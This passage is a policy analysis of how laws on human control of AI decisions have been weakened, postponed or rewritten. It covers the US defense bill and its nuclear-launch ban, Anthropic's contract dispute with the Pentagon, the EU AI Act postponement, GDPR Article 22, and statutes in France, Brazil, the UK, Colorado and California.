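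These details are more useful than the general standard because a court or an inspector can check whether a weapon has a working way to stop it. The draft still relies on the executive branch for much of the checking. It assigns realistic testing to the Pentagon's office of operational test and evaluation, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds. The draft also doesn't mention the directive's waiver process, and Basumallik and colleagues say this leaves unclear whether the process would remain in force. Congress ought to settle this in the text, because the department would probably claim it could still grant waivers.

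The draft categorically forbids using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Its ban would be binding and have higher legal standing than the framework's prohibition, but it appears to be narrower. Members of both parties sought a similar ban in 2023.

| Text | Warning the president of an attack | Deciding to launch | Carrying out the order | Who can remove the rule |
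|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework under NSM-25 | Keeps a human in the loop | Assumes the president decides | Keeps a human in the loop | The president, who appears to have done so in 2026 |
| Fiscal 2025 policy statement | No specific rule | Assumes the president decides | AI "should not" compromise the need for human action | Congress |
| NSPM-11, public text | No rule | No rule | No rule | The president |
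| Senate committee's draft | No specific rule | Forbids the use of AI | No specific rule | Congress, once the draft is law |

If a president launched nuclear weapons because an AI system had wrongly reported an attack, the president would arguably still have made the decision personally, as the draft requires. A broad reading of "decision" might also rule out AI advice, but the text doesn't clearly do so. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban AI in nuclear targeting, but the draft would not.

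The House text would instead give the Pentagon a year to update its policy, and would require procedures identifying who is responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending a use of force. It would also extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called that a "big change". The directive was written for weapons, so it doesn't clearly cover software that proposes targets for people to strike. The military has used one such system, Maven, in targeting since at least 2019, according to Just Security. An officer who approves its list of targets satisfies most ideas of human control, but may know little about those targets beyond what the software shows.

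Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress could let a detailed statute expire after a year or two, so that legislators would have to revisit it as the technology changes. That would be a mistake for the central requirement of human judgment, because if Congress failed to agree on a replacement, the rule would disappear without anyone voting against it. A deadline for reviewing the statute would prompt the same discussion while keeping the rule in force.

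### A must-pass bill that hasn't passed

The House and Senate may fail to agree on a defense bill. On 14 July, Senate Democrats blocked the bill because they opposed the administration's war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*. The House passed its version eight days later, 216 to 212. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reports that the House also arranged to attach a disputed voter identification bill before sending the package to the Senate. Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until that bill reached him.

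In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House bill with the Senate committee's draft. Later that month, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to put strong guardrails in the final text. Congress doesn't appear to have enacted the bill by early December, so the requirements in the Senate draft are not yet law.

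The draft's rules on human judgment did not cause the delay. Democrats wrote most of them, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them into its text. But a provision in a large bill cannot become law until the whole bill does, and the sixty-vote threshold that would protect the nuclear ban from repeal also makes it harder to adopt. Putting the ban in the annual bill would make later repeal easier, because Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, and opponents could try each year to remove the ban in a few lines of a long text that most members want to pass.

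The executive can take some steps without waiting for Congress. In September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone programs together, though creating one requires a statute. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the officials in charge aim to have it operating by October 2027. They write in the memo that if Congress doesn't act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Delegation might not create a full command, but it could put many more autonomous weapons into use before Congress settles the rules for them.

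### Anthropic's attempt to hold the line by contract

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, tried to limit the Pentagon's use of them through a 2025 contract worth up to $200 million. Its terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The executive branch can rewrite a directive alone, but it needs the other party's consent to change a contract. When Hegseth's strategy required "any lawful use" terms, Anthropic refused to drop its two limits.

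The Pentagon said it didn't intend to use Claude for either purpose. It argued that the law and its own policies already governed such uses, and that a private company should not decide what the military may do. The argument about private companies is a strong one, because voters can't remove Anthropic's managers. Anthropic answered that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The argument about existing policy was weaker than it sounded, because much of that policy was Directive 3000.09. A supplier that relies on department policy has no protection if the department changes it, and three months later the president ordered a rewrite.

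On 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Congress created that power mainly to stop adversaries from using suppliers to sabotage or spy on government systems. Anthropic sued in March, and on 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, issued a preliminary injunction against the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public position. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation, made under another procurement statute, while it considered Anthropic's challenge.

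The injunction protected Anthropic from punishment, but Judge Lin didn't require the Pentagon to keep buying Claude or to accept the company's terms, including those limits. The government can end most contracts for its own convenience, and the Pentagon had other suppliers. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the February deadline. The language it published bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. That clause depends heavily on the directive, although OpenAI said the contract fixed the rules as they stood when it signed. By May the department had announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, according to the White House.

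NSPM-11 then made it harder for companies to offer this kind of limit. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or block the use of an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies whose conduct is repeatedly inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI leaves Americans exposed.

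The government has a sound reason to prevent a supplier from switching off a system during a battle. But the clause may also cover a model that its maker has trained to refuse to fire without a person's approval, because such a model can "prevent use" of itself. Agency heads can make exceptions for a company they need, for up to a year at a time, and must report each one to two of the president's advisers. Directive 3000.09 sets no time limit on Pentagon waivers of the review for autonomous weapons.

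## The postponement of the EU AI Act's human-oversight duties

The European Union put its rules on human oversight of AI in the AI Act, which has the same legal rank as a statute. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most of its oversight duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, a second regulation postponed them to December 2027, so no government office has had to comply with them yet.

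### What the Act demands

The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a high-risk AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. A welfare ministry that uses such a system is a deployer, and it is also the provider if it built the system itself rather than buying it.

Under Article 14, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. According to a summary on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, these measures should be proportional to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The article doesn't require a person to decide each case, so software that stops welfare payments by itself could comply if a trained official can watch it, reverse its decisions and switch it off.

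Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority may be the hardest of these to provide, because an official who needs a manager's permission for every override doesn't have it. The article sets no limit on caseloads, so the invented benefits officer with 400 files a day could be competent, trained and fully authorized and still have no time to read them. A court might read "necessary support" to include enough time, though this isn't explicit in the text.

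It is also unclear how anyone would check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive studies of whether the oversight works. A checklist would confirm that the officer has a stop button and a training certificate, but finding out whether she notices when the software is wrong would take a study.

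Article 14 comes closest to a human-decision requirement in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately verified it. The Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lets both people work for the same organization and lets one of them be the system's operator. The check doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Governments have most use for face recognition in those fields, and a national parliament can remove the check there without any change to the Act.

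### Government uses inside and outside the Act

An annex to the Act lists the stand-alone uses that count as high-risk. They include software that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits, so the Act would cover the system that marks a family's payment for termination. The list also includes many police tools, systems that help examine asylum and visa applications, and systems that help judges interpret and apply the law. A second group of high-risk systems is safety components in products such as medical devices and lifts.

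The Act's largest exclusion is for AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company operates it. A system that an intelligence service shares with the ordinary police falls under the Act, because its use is no longer exclusively for those purposes. But the government that uses a system makes the first judgment about its purpose, often in secret.

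A listed use can also be exempt if the system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. The provider applies this test to its own product. The test resembles the "principal basis" test in the American memoranda, but it is stricter because a system that profiles people is always high-risk and a provider that claims the exemption must register the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed abolishing the registration requirement in 2025, but Parliament and the member states kept a shorter version.

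Enforcement against governments may be weak even after the duties start. The Act lets each member state decide how far its authorities can fine public bodies, so a government could exempt its own welfare offices.

### From proposal to postponement in under eight months

The Commission proposed the postponement on 19 November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Parliament adopted its amendments by a large majority on 26 March 2026. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement in a trilogue on 7 May. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Truth on the Market, 2026) describes a trilogue as a closed-door negotiation that often settles the final shape of EU legislation.

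Parliament and the Council had already agreed on the text before the later votes. In a letter of 13 May, the Council promised to approve Parliament's version if it matched the agreement. Parliament replaced its March amendments with the negotiated text on 16 June (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the Council approved it on 29 June. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, as "a matter of urgency".

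The AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to adoption, but postponing its central duties took less than eight months. Opponents of the delay could have made the duties start automatically on 2 August by holding up the agreement for a few more weeks. Requiring a majority in both institutions therefore gave the duties little protection once most governments and most members of Parliament wanted more time.

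One reason for the postponement may be that nobody yet depended on the duties. Ragusa's research on American laws suggests that a law becomes harder to repeal once people benefit from it. In Europe, no claimant had used these protections, and few offices had hired people to provide them. A legislature that wants an oversight rule to last should probably bring at least part of it into force immediately.

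### Who controls the start date

Under the Commission's first proposal, the duties would have begun six months after the Commission decided that enough technical standards and other support were available for stand-alone systems, and twelve months after that decision for products. If the Commission made no decision, they would have begun on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for products.

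Parliament and the Council dropped the Commission's decision and kept the two final dates.

| Type of system | Original date | Commission's proposal | Adopted date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, including benefits and policing | 2 August 2026 | Six months after a Commission decision, at the latest 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of products | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after a Commission decision, at the latest 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |

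Under the proposal, the Commission could have started the benefits duties in April 2027 by finding in October 2026 that the standards were good enough, or delayed them until December 2027 by doing nothing. Every company and ministry that wanted more time would have had a reason to lobby the Commission. Under the adopted text, the Commission can't change the date alone, and another postponement would need a vote in Parliament and the Council.

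The drawback of the fixed dates is that they gave everyone the longest delay the Commission had asked for. Even if the standards are ready by spring 2027, the duties will not apply until December. The conditional design would have tied the length of the delay to the reason for it. But it would also have let an executive body decide when a check on executives began, so the fixed dates are the better choice.

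The Commission keeps some indirect control. It alone can formally propose another postponement, and it writes much of the guidance whose lateness helped justify this one. The new regulation's preamble says the Commission should have the supporting measures in place in due time, but the operative articles set no penalty if it fails.

### Reasons for the delay and objections to it

The official case for postponement is that providers couldn't reasonably comply in 2026. Standards bodies hadn't finished the technical standards that tell companies how to satisfy the Act, and some governments had been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise it. According to the preamble, keeping the original date would have raised costs by more than it was worth. This concern is reasonable for a small company that has to prove its product complies but has no agreed test to use. It is weaker for governments,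 which voted themselves more time because of missing authorities they were partly responsible for.

In January 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors EU institutions, expressed concern about delaying core protections while AI was developing so quickly. They asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original date for some duties. Parliament and the Council answered that the duties were hard to apply without standards and authorities, and postponed all the oversight duties.

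That answer fits Article 14's design duty better than Article 26's staffing duty. A provider may need a standard to build adequate controls, but a welfare office doesn't need one to name an official, train her and let her overrule the software. She would have fewer tools if the provider hadn't built the controls, but lawmakers could still have started the staffing duty in 2026 and the design duty later.

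*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that unions, consumer organizations and many civil society groups called the whole package the biggest step backwards for digital fundamental rights. Michael McGrath, the European commissioner for justice and consumer protection, rejects that description. "Simplification for the European Commission does not mean deregulation," he told a privacy conference in November (Duball, 2026, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*).

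McGrath has a point about the text, since the regulation leaves the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, notes that the regulation rolled back nothing already in force and added bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent and on AI that makes child abuse material. But the oversight duties start in December 2027, or in 2030 if the office already had the software, so they will not help a family whose payment stops in the summer of 2027.

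Critics also object to the procedure. Turki (2026) notes in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that the Commission proposed the package without a full impact assessment. The Commission instead published a staff working document and presented the AI changes as targeted. That defense is plausible for a change of date, but this one affects much more than the sixteen months of delay.

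### Systems already in use

Under the Act, if a high-risk system is put on the market or into service before the duties start, a private company can keep using it indefinitely without meeting them, unless its design changes significantly. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. That deadline was in the original Act and hasn't moved, but the postponement lets far more systems qualify for it.

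Suppose a city's welfare office installs software that can stop payments.

| When the office installs the software | Oversight duties under the old dates | Oversight duties under the new dates |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026, no significant change since | From 2 August 2030 | From 2 August 2030 |
| October 2026, no significant change since | From the first day | From 2 August 2030 |
| October 2026, redesigned in March 2028 | From the first day | From the redesign |
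| January 2029, a model first sold in 2027 | From the first day | From 2 August 2030 |
| January 2029, a model first sold in 2028 | From the first day | From the first day |

In the second row, a sixteen-month postponement delays the duties by almost four years. The fourth row follows from a clarification in the new regulation's preamble that the grace period depends on when the first unit of a model went on sale or into use, and also covers later units of the same design. An office could therefore buy software in 2029 and lawfully run it for more than a year without meeting the Act's oversight duties.

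These rules reward agencies that buy AI systems before December 2027 and then avoid significant changes. The effect depends on how often agencies replace or redesign their systems. AI improves so fast that many will want a new model within a year or two, and a large enough change would bring the duties in early. But the provider will usually be the first to judge whether a change is significant. An agency short of money might also keep an old system, which could leave the people affected with both the worst software and the least oversight.

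A separate grace period covers AI components of the EU's large databases for borders, visas and police cooperation. Components that went into service before 2 August 2027 have until the end of 2030 to comply.

### Emergency exceptions and the Commission's new powers

High-risk systems normally need a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the Act's requirements, before anyone can use them. Article 46 allows exceptions for public security, the protection of life and health, and a few other urgent reasons. A national supervisory authority can authorize a particular system for a limited period while the assessment is under way. In more urgent cases, police or civil protection services can start using a system and request authorization during or after its use. If the authority refuses, they must stop using the system at once and discard the results.

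The authority may grant permission only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's requirements, which include Article 14. As with the Pentagon's waivers for autonomous weapons, an emergency removes an advance check but leaves the standard in place. The European rule is tighter because someone outside the police must approve the use afterwards. But discarding the results may not help much if officers have already arrested someone.

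In urgent cases, police can also start using live face recognition in public places without the prior authorization they normally need from a judge or an independent authority, but they must apply for it within 24 hours. The same article forbids any decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the system's output. That rule has applied since February 2025, and lawmakers didn't postpone it.

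The new regulation gives the Commission a waiver-like power to limit specific duties, including human oversight under Article 14, for AI in certain products where other EU product law provides equivalent or better protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027, and either Parliament or the Council can block its decision within three months. The power doesn't cover stand-alone systems such as benefits software.

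Lawmakers went further with machinery, exempting it from the direct application of most of the Act and telling the Commission to write matching requirements into machinery law by August 2028. The Commission will then be able to amend the oversight rule for an AI-controlled industrial robot more easily than a statute can be amended, although it must keep the protection consistent with the Act.

### The separate fight over Article 22

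Until the AI Act's duties apply, Article 22 of the GDPR is the main European protection for a family whose benefits have stopped because of software. It gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorizes it with safeguards, or the person explicitly consents.

The Commission proposed rewriting this article in a separate bill on the same day it proposed the AI postponement. The new wording would replace the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with a list of situations in which they are allowed. It would also let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that this abandons a prohibition with limited exceptions. Business groups say the change usefully clarifies what the law already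 permits.

The direct effect on welfare offices would be small, because they rarely decide benefits under a contract. A national parliament that wants software to stop payments can already authorize this, provided that the law includes safeguards. The indirect effect could be larger, because courts tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly and might be more generous to an agency if the article began with a permission.

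The member states seem to have resisted the changes to the structure of Article 22. They discussed a compromise draft dated 20 February 2026, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the changes appeared to be gone. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, two weeks after a failed attempt, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the final text had stronger protection for trade secrets, which Germany had demanded. The main reported disputes were about trade secrets, cookies and personal data, which suggests that the governments had not revived the Article 22 changes, though this is weaker evidence than the wording itself.

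Parliament has yet to adopt its own position. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and Rudl expects a decision in February 2027, after which negotiations with the Council can begin. As of December 2026, Article 22 therefore still applies with its original wording, whereas Britain has replaced its version. Regulators are also still enforcing Article 22. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links it to a fine of 825 million euros against Uber.

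The two bills started together, but the AI bill became law in July, while the bill covering the GDPR may take another year. The AI bill had a deadline, and legislators can agree more easily to delay duties than to change an existing right. Article 22 also has defenders that the AI Act's duties lacked, because it has applied since 2018 and regulators, unions and drivers have used the GDPR in disputes. But the Commission's proposal is still before Parliament, and negotiators could restore the Article 22 change in 2027, while public offices are deciding whether to install new software before the December deadline.

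## Changes to human-decision statutes in France, Brazil, the United Kingdom and US states

Article 22 of the GDPR comes from a French law. In January 1978, after a newspaper exposed a government plan to link citizens' files, France passed one of the first national data protection acts. It limited what officials could decide from an automated profile. The European Union adopted the idea in a 1995 directive and later in the GDPR. France has since relaxed the rule for its own government offices. Brazil, Britain and Colorado have changed similar rules, and California has just adopted one.

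### France

The 1978 act barred courts from basing a judgment about someone's conduct even partly on an automated profile. Administrative and private decisions could not be based solely on such a profile, so a nominal human signature was enough. To close this gap, the Conseil d'État, which advises the government and is the highest administrative court, recommended in 2014 that human intervention be real and not merely formal, as quoted in a parliamentary question published by the Assemblée nationale.

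The rule for administrative decisions lasted forty years. In 2018 the government's bill to adapt French law to the GDPR allowed agencies to make individual decisions by algorithm alone, which the GDPR permits with safeguards. The Senate's rapporteur, the member who examines a bill for the committee, proposed an amendment that would have let software decide only when it strictly applied legal rules to facts that someone had established in another way (Sénat, *Aperçu de l'amendement*, 2022). Software could then have calculated a tax from a declared income, but not decided whether the taxpayer had lied. The rapporteur also wanted a decision to be void if it didn't mention the algorithm. The National Assembly, which had the last word, kept this provision but dropped the limit on what software could decide.

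The final law also bars the algorithm from using data on health, ethnic origin, political opinions and similar matters, and bars agencies from deciding administrative appeals by algorithm alone. The agency must control the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain, in detail and intelligibly, how it treated the person concerned. An amendment published by the Assemblée nationale proposed this requirement so that agencies would not rely on systems they no longer control, and gave deep learning as an example.

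A group of senators took the law to the Constitutional Council (Conseil constitutionnel), which can review a statute before the president signs it. They argued that an agency using self-learning software would give up its own judgment and let the software make the rules. In *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018), the Council upheld the provision allowing automated decisions, reasoning that the law lets agencies apply only rules they have set in advance and that people keep the right to an explanation and an appeal. But it read the duty of control to mean that an agency may not base a decision exclusively on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and validation, a limit the text didn't spell out.

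The Council approved the main change, so it preserved the human-decision requirement only in part. The limit it set may also be less secure than one would expect from a constitutional ruling, because the Council derived it from a clause in the statute. A later parliament could delete that clause, and the Council would then have to decide whether the Constitution itself requires the limit. It would probably be reluctant to approve the deletion, because it relied on the safeguards to uphold the law. The Conseil constitutionnel (2023) still included the 2018 decision in its dossier of case law on algorithms when it reviewed the use of AI cameras for the Paris Olympics.

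Better software has made the ban on self-revising algorithms easier to satisfy than it appears. If developers freeze a model after training it, the model doesn't revise its rules while in use. A ministry could retrain it every month and still comply with the ruling by having an official approve each version. For a large neural network, explaining a particular decision in detail is probably harder than complying with the ban.

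If the family in the benefits example lived in France, software could lawfully stop its payment. The letter would have to mention the algorithm, and a person would have to take part in deciding the appeal. If the benefit depended on health data, as disability benefits do, software could not make the decision alone.

Agencies can avoid these safeguards by giving an official a small part in the decision. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020) concerns the algorithms that universities use to sort applications. The Conseil constitutionnel accepted that these decisions were not fully automated, because a committee must assess each application. A later report on Vie publique, the government's public information site, raises the question of what the human intervention consists of when an agency calls a decision only "partially automated". The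 Conseil d'État raised much the same problem in 2014.

### Brazil

Brazil's data protection law of August 2018 let people request a review "by a natural person" of any solely automated decision that affected their interests. The law (Presidência da República, *Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados Pessoais*, 2018) covers public bodies as well as companies and was due to take effect in 2020.

President Michel Temer removed the requirement for a human reviewer from Brazil's data protection law on 27 December 2018, 135 days after the law's adoption and five days before he left office. He used a provisional measure, a decree that takes effect as law immediately but lapses unless Congress converts it into a statute within a few months. The measure mainly created a data protection authority, but it also deleted the words *por pessoa natural* ("by a natural person") from the article on automated decisions.

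When Congress converted the measure into law, it tried to restore the requirement that a natural person carry out the review. The paragraph it added left the detailed rules to the new authority, which was to take account of an organization's size and the volume of data it handled, so a small firm might have had lighter duties than a bank.

President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the paragraph in July 2019. The ministries of the economy and of science and technology, the federal comptroller and the central bank had asked him to, according to the veto message (Presidência da República, 2019). Bolsonaro said human review would make many companies' business models unworkable, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2019). He also expected it to make credit scarcer and more expensive.

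Congress could have overridden the veto with an absolute majority in each house, a lower threshold than in the United States, but let it stand on 2 October 2019. *Congresso aprecia veto ao artigo 20 da LGPD* (2019), published by Serpro, the government's data-processing company, explains that as a result people can still demand a review, but another machine may carry it out.

The president's reasons for the veto concerned lenders and startups, and they hardly apply to a welfare office, which doesn't compete for customers and whose decisions people can't avoid by going elsewhere. Congress could have required human review only for public bodies, and the president would have needed different grounds to veto that requirement.

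The drafting also made the veto easier. A Brazilian president can veto a whole paragraph but not individual words. Because Congress put the human reviewer in a separate paragraph, Bolsonaro could veto that requirement and keep the popular right to a review. If Congress had restored the three words to the main sentence, he would have had to veto the whole sentence to remove them.

### The United Kingdom

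Britain kept the European Union's Article 22 after leaving. In 2021, a government taskforce recommended dropping it. Conservative ministers decided to rewrite it instead and introduced two bills, but the second failed when Parliament was dissolved for the 2024 election. Labour won, introduced its own bill that October, and enacted a similar rewrite in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Articles 22A to 22D replaced the old article on 5 February 2026, after it had applied for seven years and eight months.

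Solely automated decisions with significant effects are now generally lawful, whereas the old article allowed them only as exceptions. The organization must tell people about such decisions, let them comment on and contest them, and provide human intervention if they ask. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, remain under a stricter rule and generally need explicit consent or a legal basis tied to a substantial public interest.

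This probably changes less for benefit claimants than for people dealing with other public offices. Since 1998, a separate statute has let computers make many British social security decisions, as long as an official is responsible for operating them. Article 22 allowed this, so it never guaranteed that an official would decide each claim. The new text may give more freedom to a council that allocates housing or a regulator that issues licences.

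The power to define the human role may matter more in the long run. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Article 22D lets the Secretary of State specify by regulation which cases do or don't have such involvement. Both houses must approve the regulations but can't amend them, and the House of Commons hasn't rejected regulations of this kind for decades.

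Suppose the district benefits officer worked in Britain, and a minister left the word "meaningful" in the statute but issued a regulation that counted approving a list of names, with a one-line summary for each, as meaningful involvement. Her 400 signatures a day would then make the decisions human in law. The families would lose their rights to information, comment and human intervention under the new articles, but would keep other data protection and appeal rights.

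The same power could strengthen the rule. Ministers could specify by regulation that a reviewer who has less than ten minutes for a case isn't meaningfully involved, and could later raise that minimum without a new Act. Courts could also strike down a definition that differed too much from the ordinary meaning. But government departments are among the largest users of automated decisions, and a minister in the same government would set the test they have to pass. Parliament could have reduced this conflict of interest and kept the flexibility by allowing ministers only to add to the requirements for human involvement.

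### Colorado

The US state laws mainly bind private employers and firms, but they show how legislators, governors and courts treat a duty to involve a person in decisions. Some of their tests would also suit government offices.

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, adopted in May 2024, was the first broad state law on AI in consequential decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. Among other duties, it required an appeal for people harmed by such a decision, with human review if technically feasible. It was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Moves to Replace AI Law’s Bias Audit Requirements with Transparency Framework* (2026). In 2025, legislators failed to agree on changes and postponed that date to 30 June 2026.

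Colorado replaced the law before it took effect. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on 9 April 2026, and the company and the state's attorney general jointly asked a federal court to suspend enforcement. The court agreed on 27 April, according to the National Law Review. Senators introduced a replacement bill, SB26-189, on 1 May. The final votes were 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on 14 May, 47 days before the old law was due to start.

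The new law dropped much of the old one, including duties of care and risk assessments, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). It kept the right to human review and defined it more exactly. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* explains that the reviewer must be trained, have authority to override the decision, consider the relevant primary evidence and not default to the system's output. But a firm owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The old law required review where technically feasible, which covered more cases, since asking a person to look at a file is nearly always feasible but may well cost more than a firm wants to pay.

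In November 2026 Attorney General Phil Weiser adopted rules for testing whether human involvement in a decision was real. The law applies only if an AI system materially influenced the decision, so before the rules, a firm could have escaped it by saying that a manager made the final choice. According to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), the state now presumes that the system's score, rank or recommendation influenced the decision if the decision-maker saw it before or while deciding.

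A firm can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person independently analysed substantial other information and had enough time, authority and expertise to do so. Decisions that went against the software also help. In the rules' example, a hiring manager who interviews every candidate and reads their work samples can probably rebut the presumption, but one who simply hires the top name on a ranked list can't.

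Colorado's rule reverses federal practice, which usually accepts an agency's own account of the role AI played. Under a similar rule, the Department of Homeland Security would have to produce evidence that its officers had looked at more than the software's match. The benefits officer with 72 seconds per file would have too little time to meet that standard.

If a rejected person asks for human review, the firm must acknowledge the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45. AI "may not assist" in the review, according to Staney. The ban ensures that a person reads the file at least once, but it will become harder to defend as AI gets better at finding errors, and a reviewer may well catch more with help from a second AI system.

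Enforcement is much weaker than the test. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 the office must give a firm 60 days to fix a violation if a fix is possible. The rules also specify when a company may decline a request for review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The US Chamber of Commerce wanted at least a year between the final rules and the start of the duties. In the Chamber's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, which respond to the October draft, Crenshaw (2026) reports that the attorney general's department offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", and he objects that such a statement doesn't bind later enforcement decisions. He is right, and Weiser's successor, who takes office in January 2027, could be stricter or more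 lenient.

The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Staney reports that the court order in xAI's case still suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. The court issued the order before the new law replaced the old one, and in the National Law Review's view the new law made many of xAI's claims moot, so it is uncertain how long the suspension will last or how much of the new law it covers.

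SB26-189 also covers decisions about essential government services and public benefits. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) uses the example of a household that loses an energy subsidy. It is less clear how a consumer protection statute would be enforced against a county welfare office, and the attorney general also represents many state agencies. The act would not give a family the right to sue on its own.

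### California

California's legislature passed a human-review bill for workplaces, SB 7, in September 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that its restrictions and notice duties were too broad. Its sponsor, State Senator Jerry McNerney, introduced a revised version, SB 947, in February 2026, and Newsom signed it on 30 September.

The No Robo Bosses Act, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids an employer to rely solely on an automated system when disciplining or firing someone. If the employer relies primarily on the system, a human must corroborate the result, and the employer may not use a result that can't be corroborated. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026) called it the first such law in the country. It applies from 1 July 2027.

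In the act, "employer" includes the state, counties, cities and school districts, so it also requires human decisions in government, but only when government acts as an employer. If a California county's software recommended dismissing the benefits officer based on how many files she closed, a person would have to check that recommendation, but the act doesn't cover decisions about the families in those files.

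Once a worker or an official shows that an employer used an automated system for a decision, the employer must prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the act. The duty to corroborate is less demanding than it sounds, because the reviewer may use the same data that produced the system's output. A manager could confirm a low productivity score by looking at the productivity figures. A union contract can waive the act if it does so explicitly and provides its own protection from algorithmic management. The civil penalty is $500 per violation.

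McNerney accepted a narrower rule. SB 7 had required employers to notify workers before using such systems, whereas SB 947 requires notice only after a disciplinary decision. In April, the bill still covered "deactivation", gig companies' word for shutting a worker out of their app, according to the California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 947* (2026). The main duty in the signed text covers only discipline and termination. The veto power narrowed the rule and delayed it by a year but didn't prevent it.

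California also has privacy regulations on automated decisions that take effect on 1 January 2027. Under these regulations, a human counts as involved only if the person can interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The regulations generally require an opt-out or an appeal to a person, but apply only to businesses above certain thresholds and exclude government benefits. A government agency could still adopt the definition of human involvement in its own rules.

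### Federal pressure on the states

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025 to discourage state regulation of AI. According to the National Law Review, the order directed the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force and singled out Colorado's 2024 law as an example of excessive regulation. Under the order, states with AI laws the administration considers onerous could also lose some federal broadband money.

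An executive order can't cancel a state statute. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation based on one, or a court ruling. Congress has several times considered pre-emption, which means overriding state laws with federal law. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on much state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In June 2026 a federal bill to override state AI laws was stuck in committee, according to Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026).

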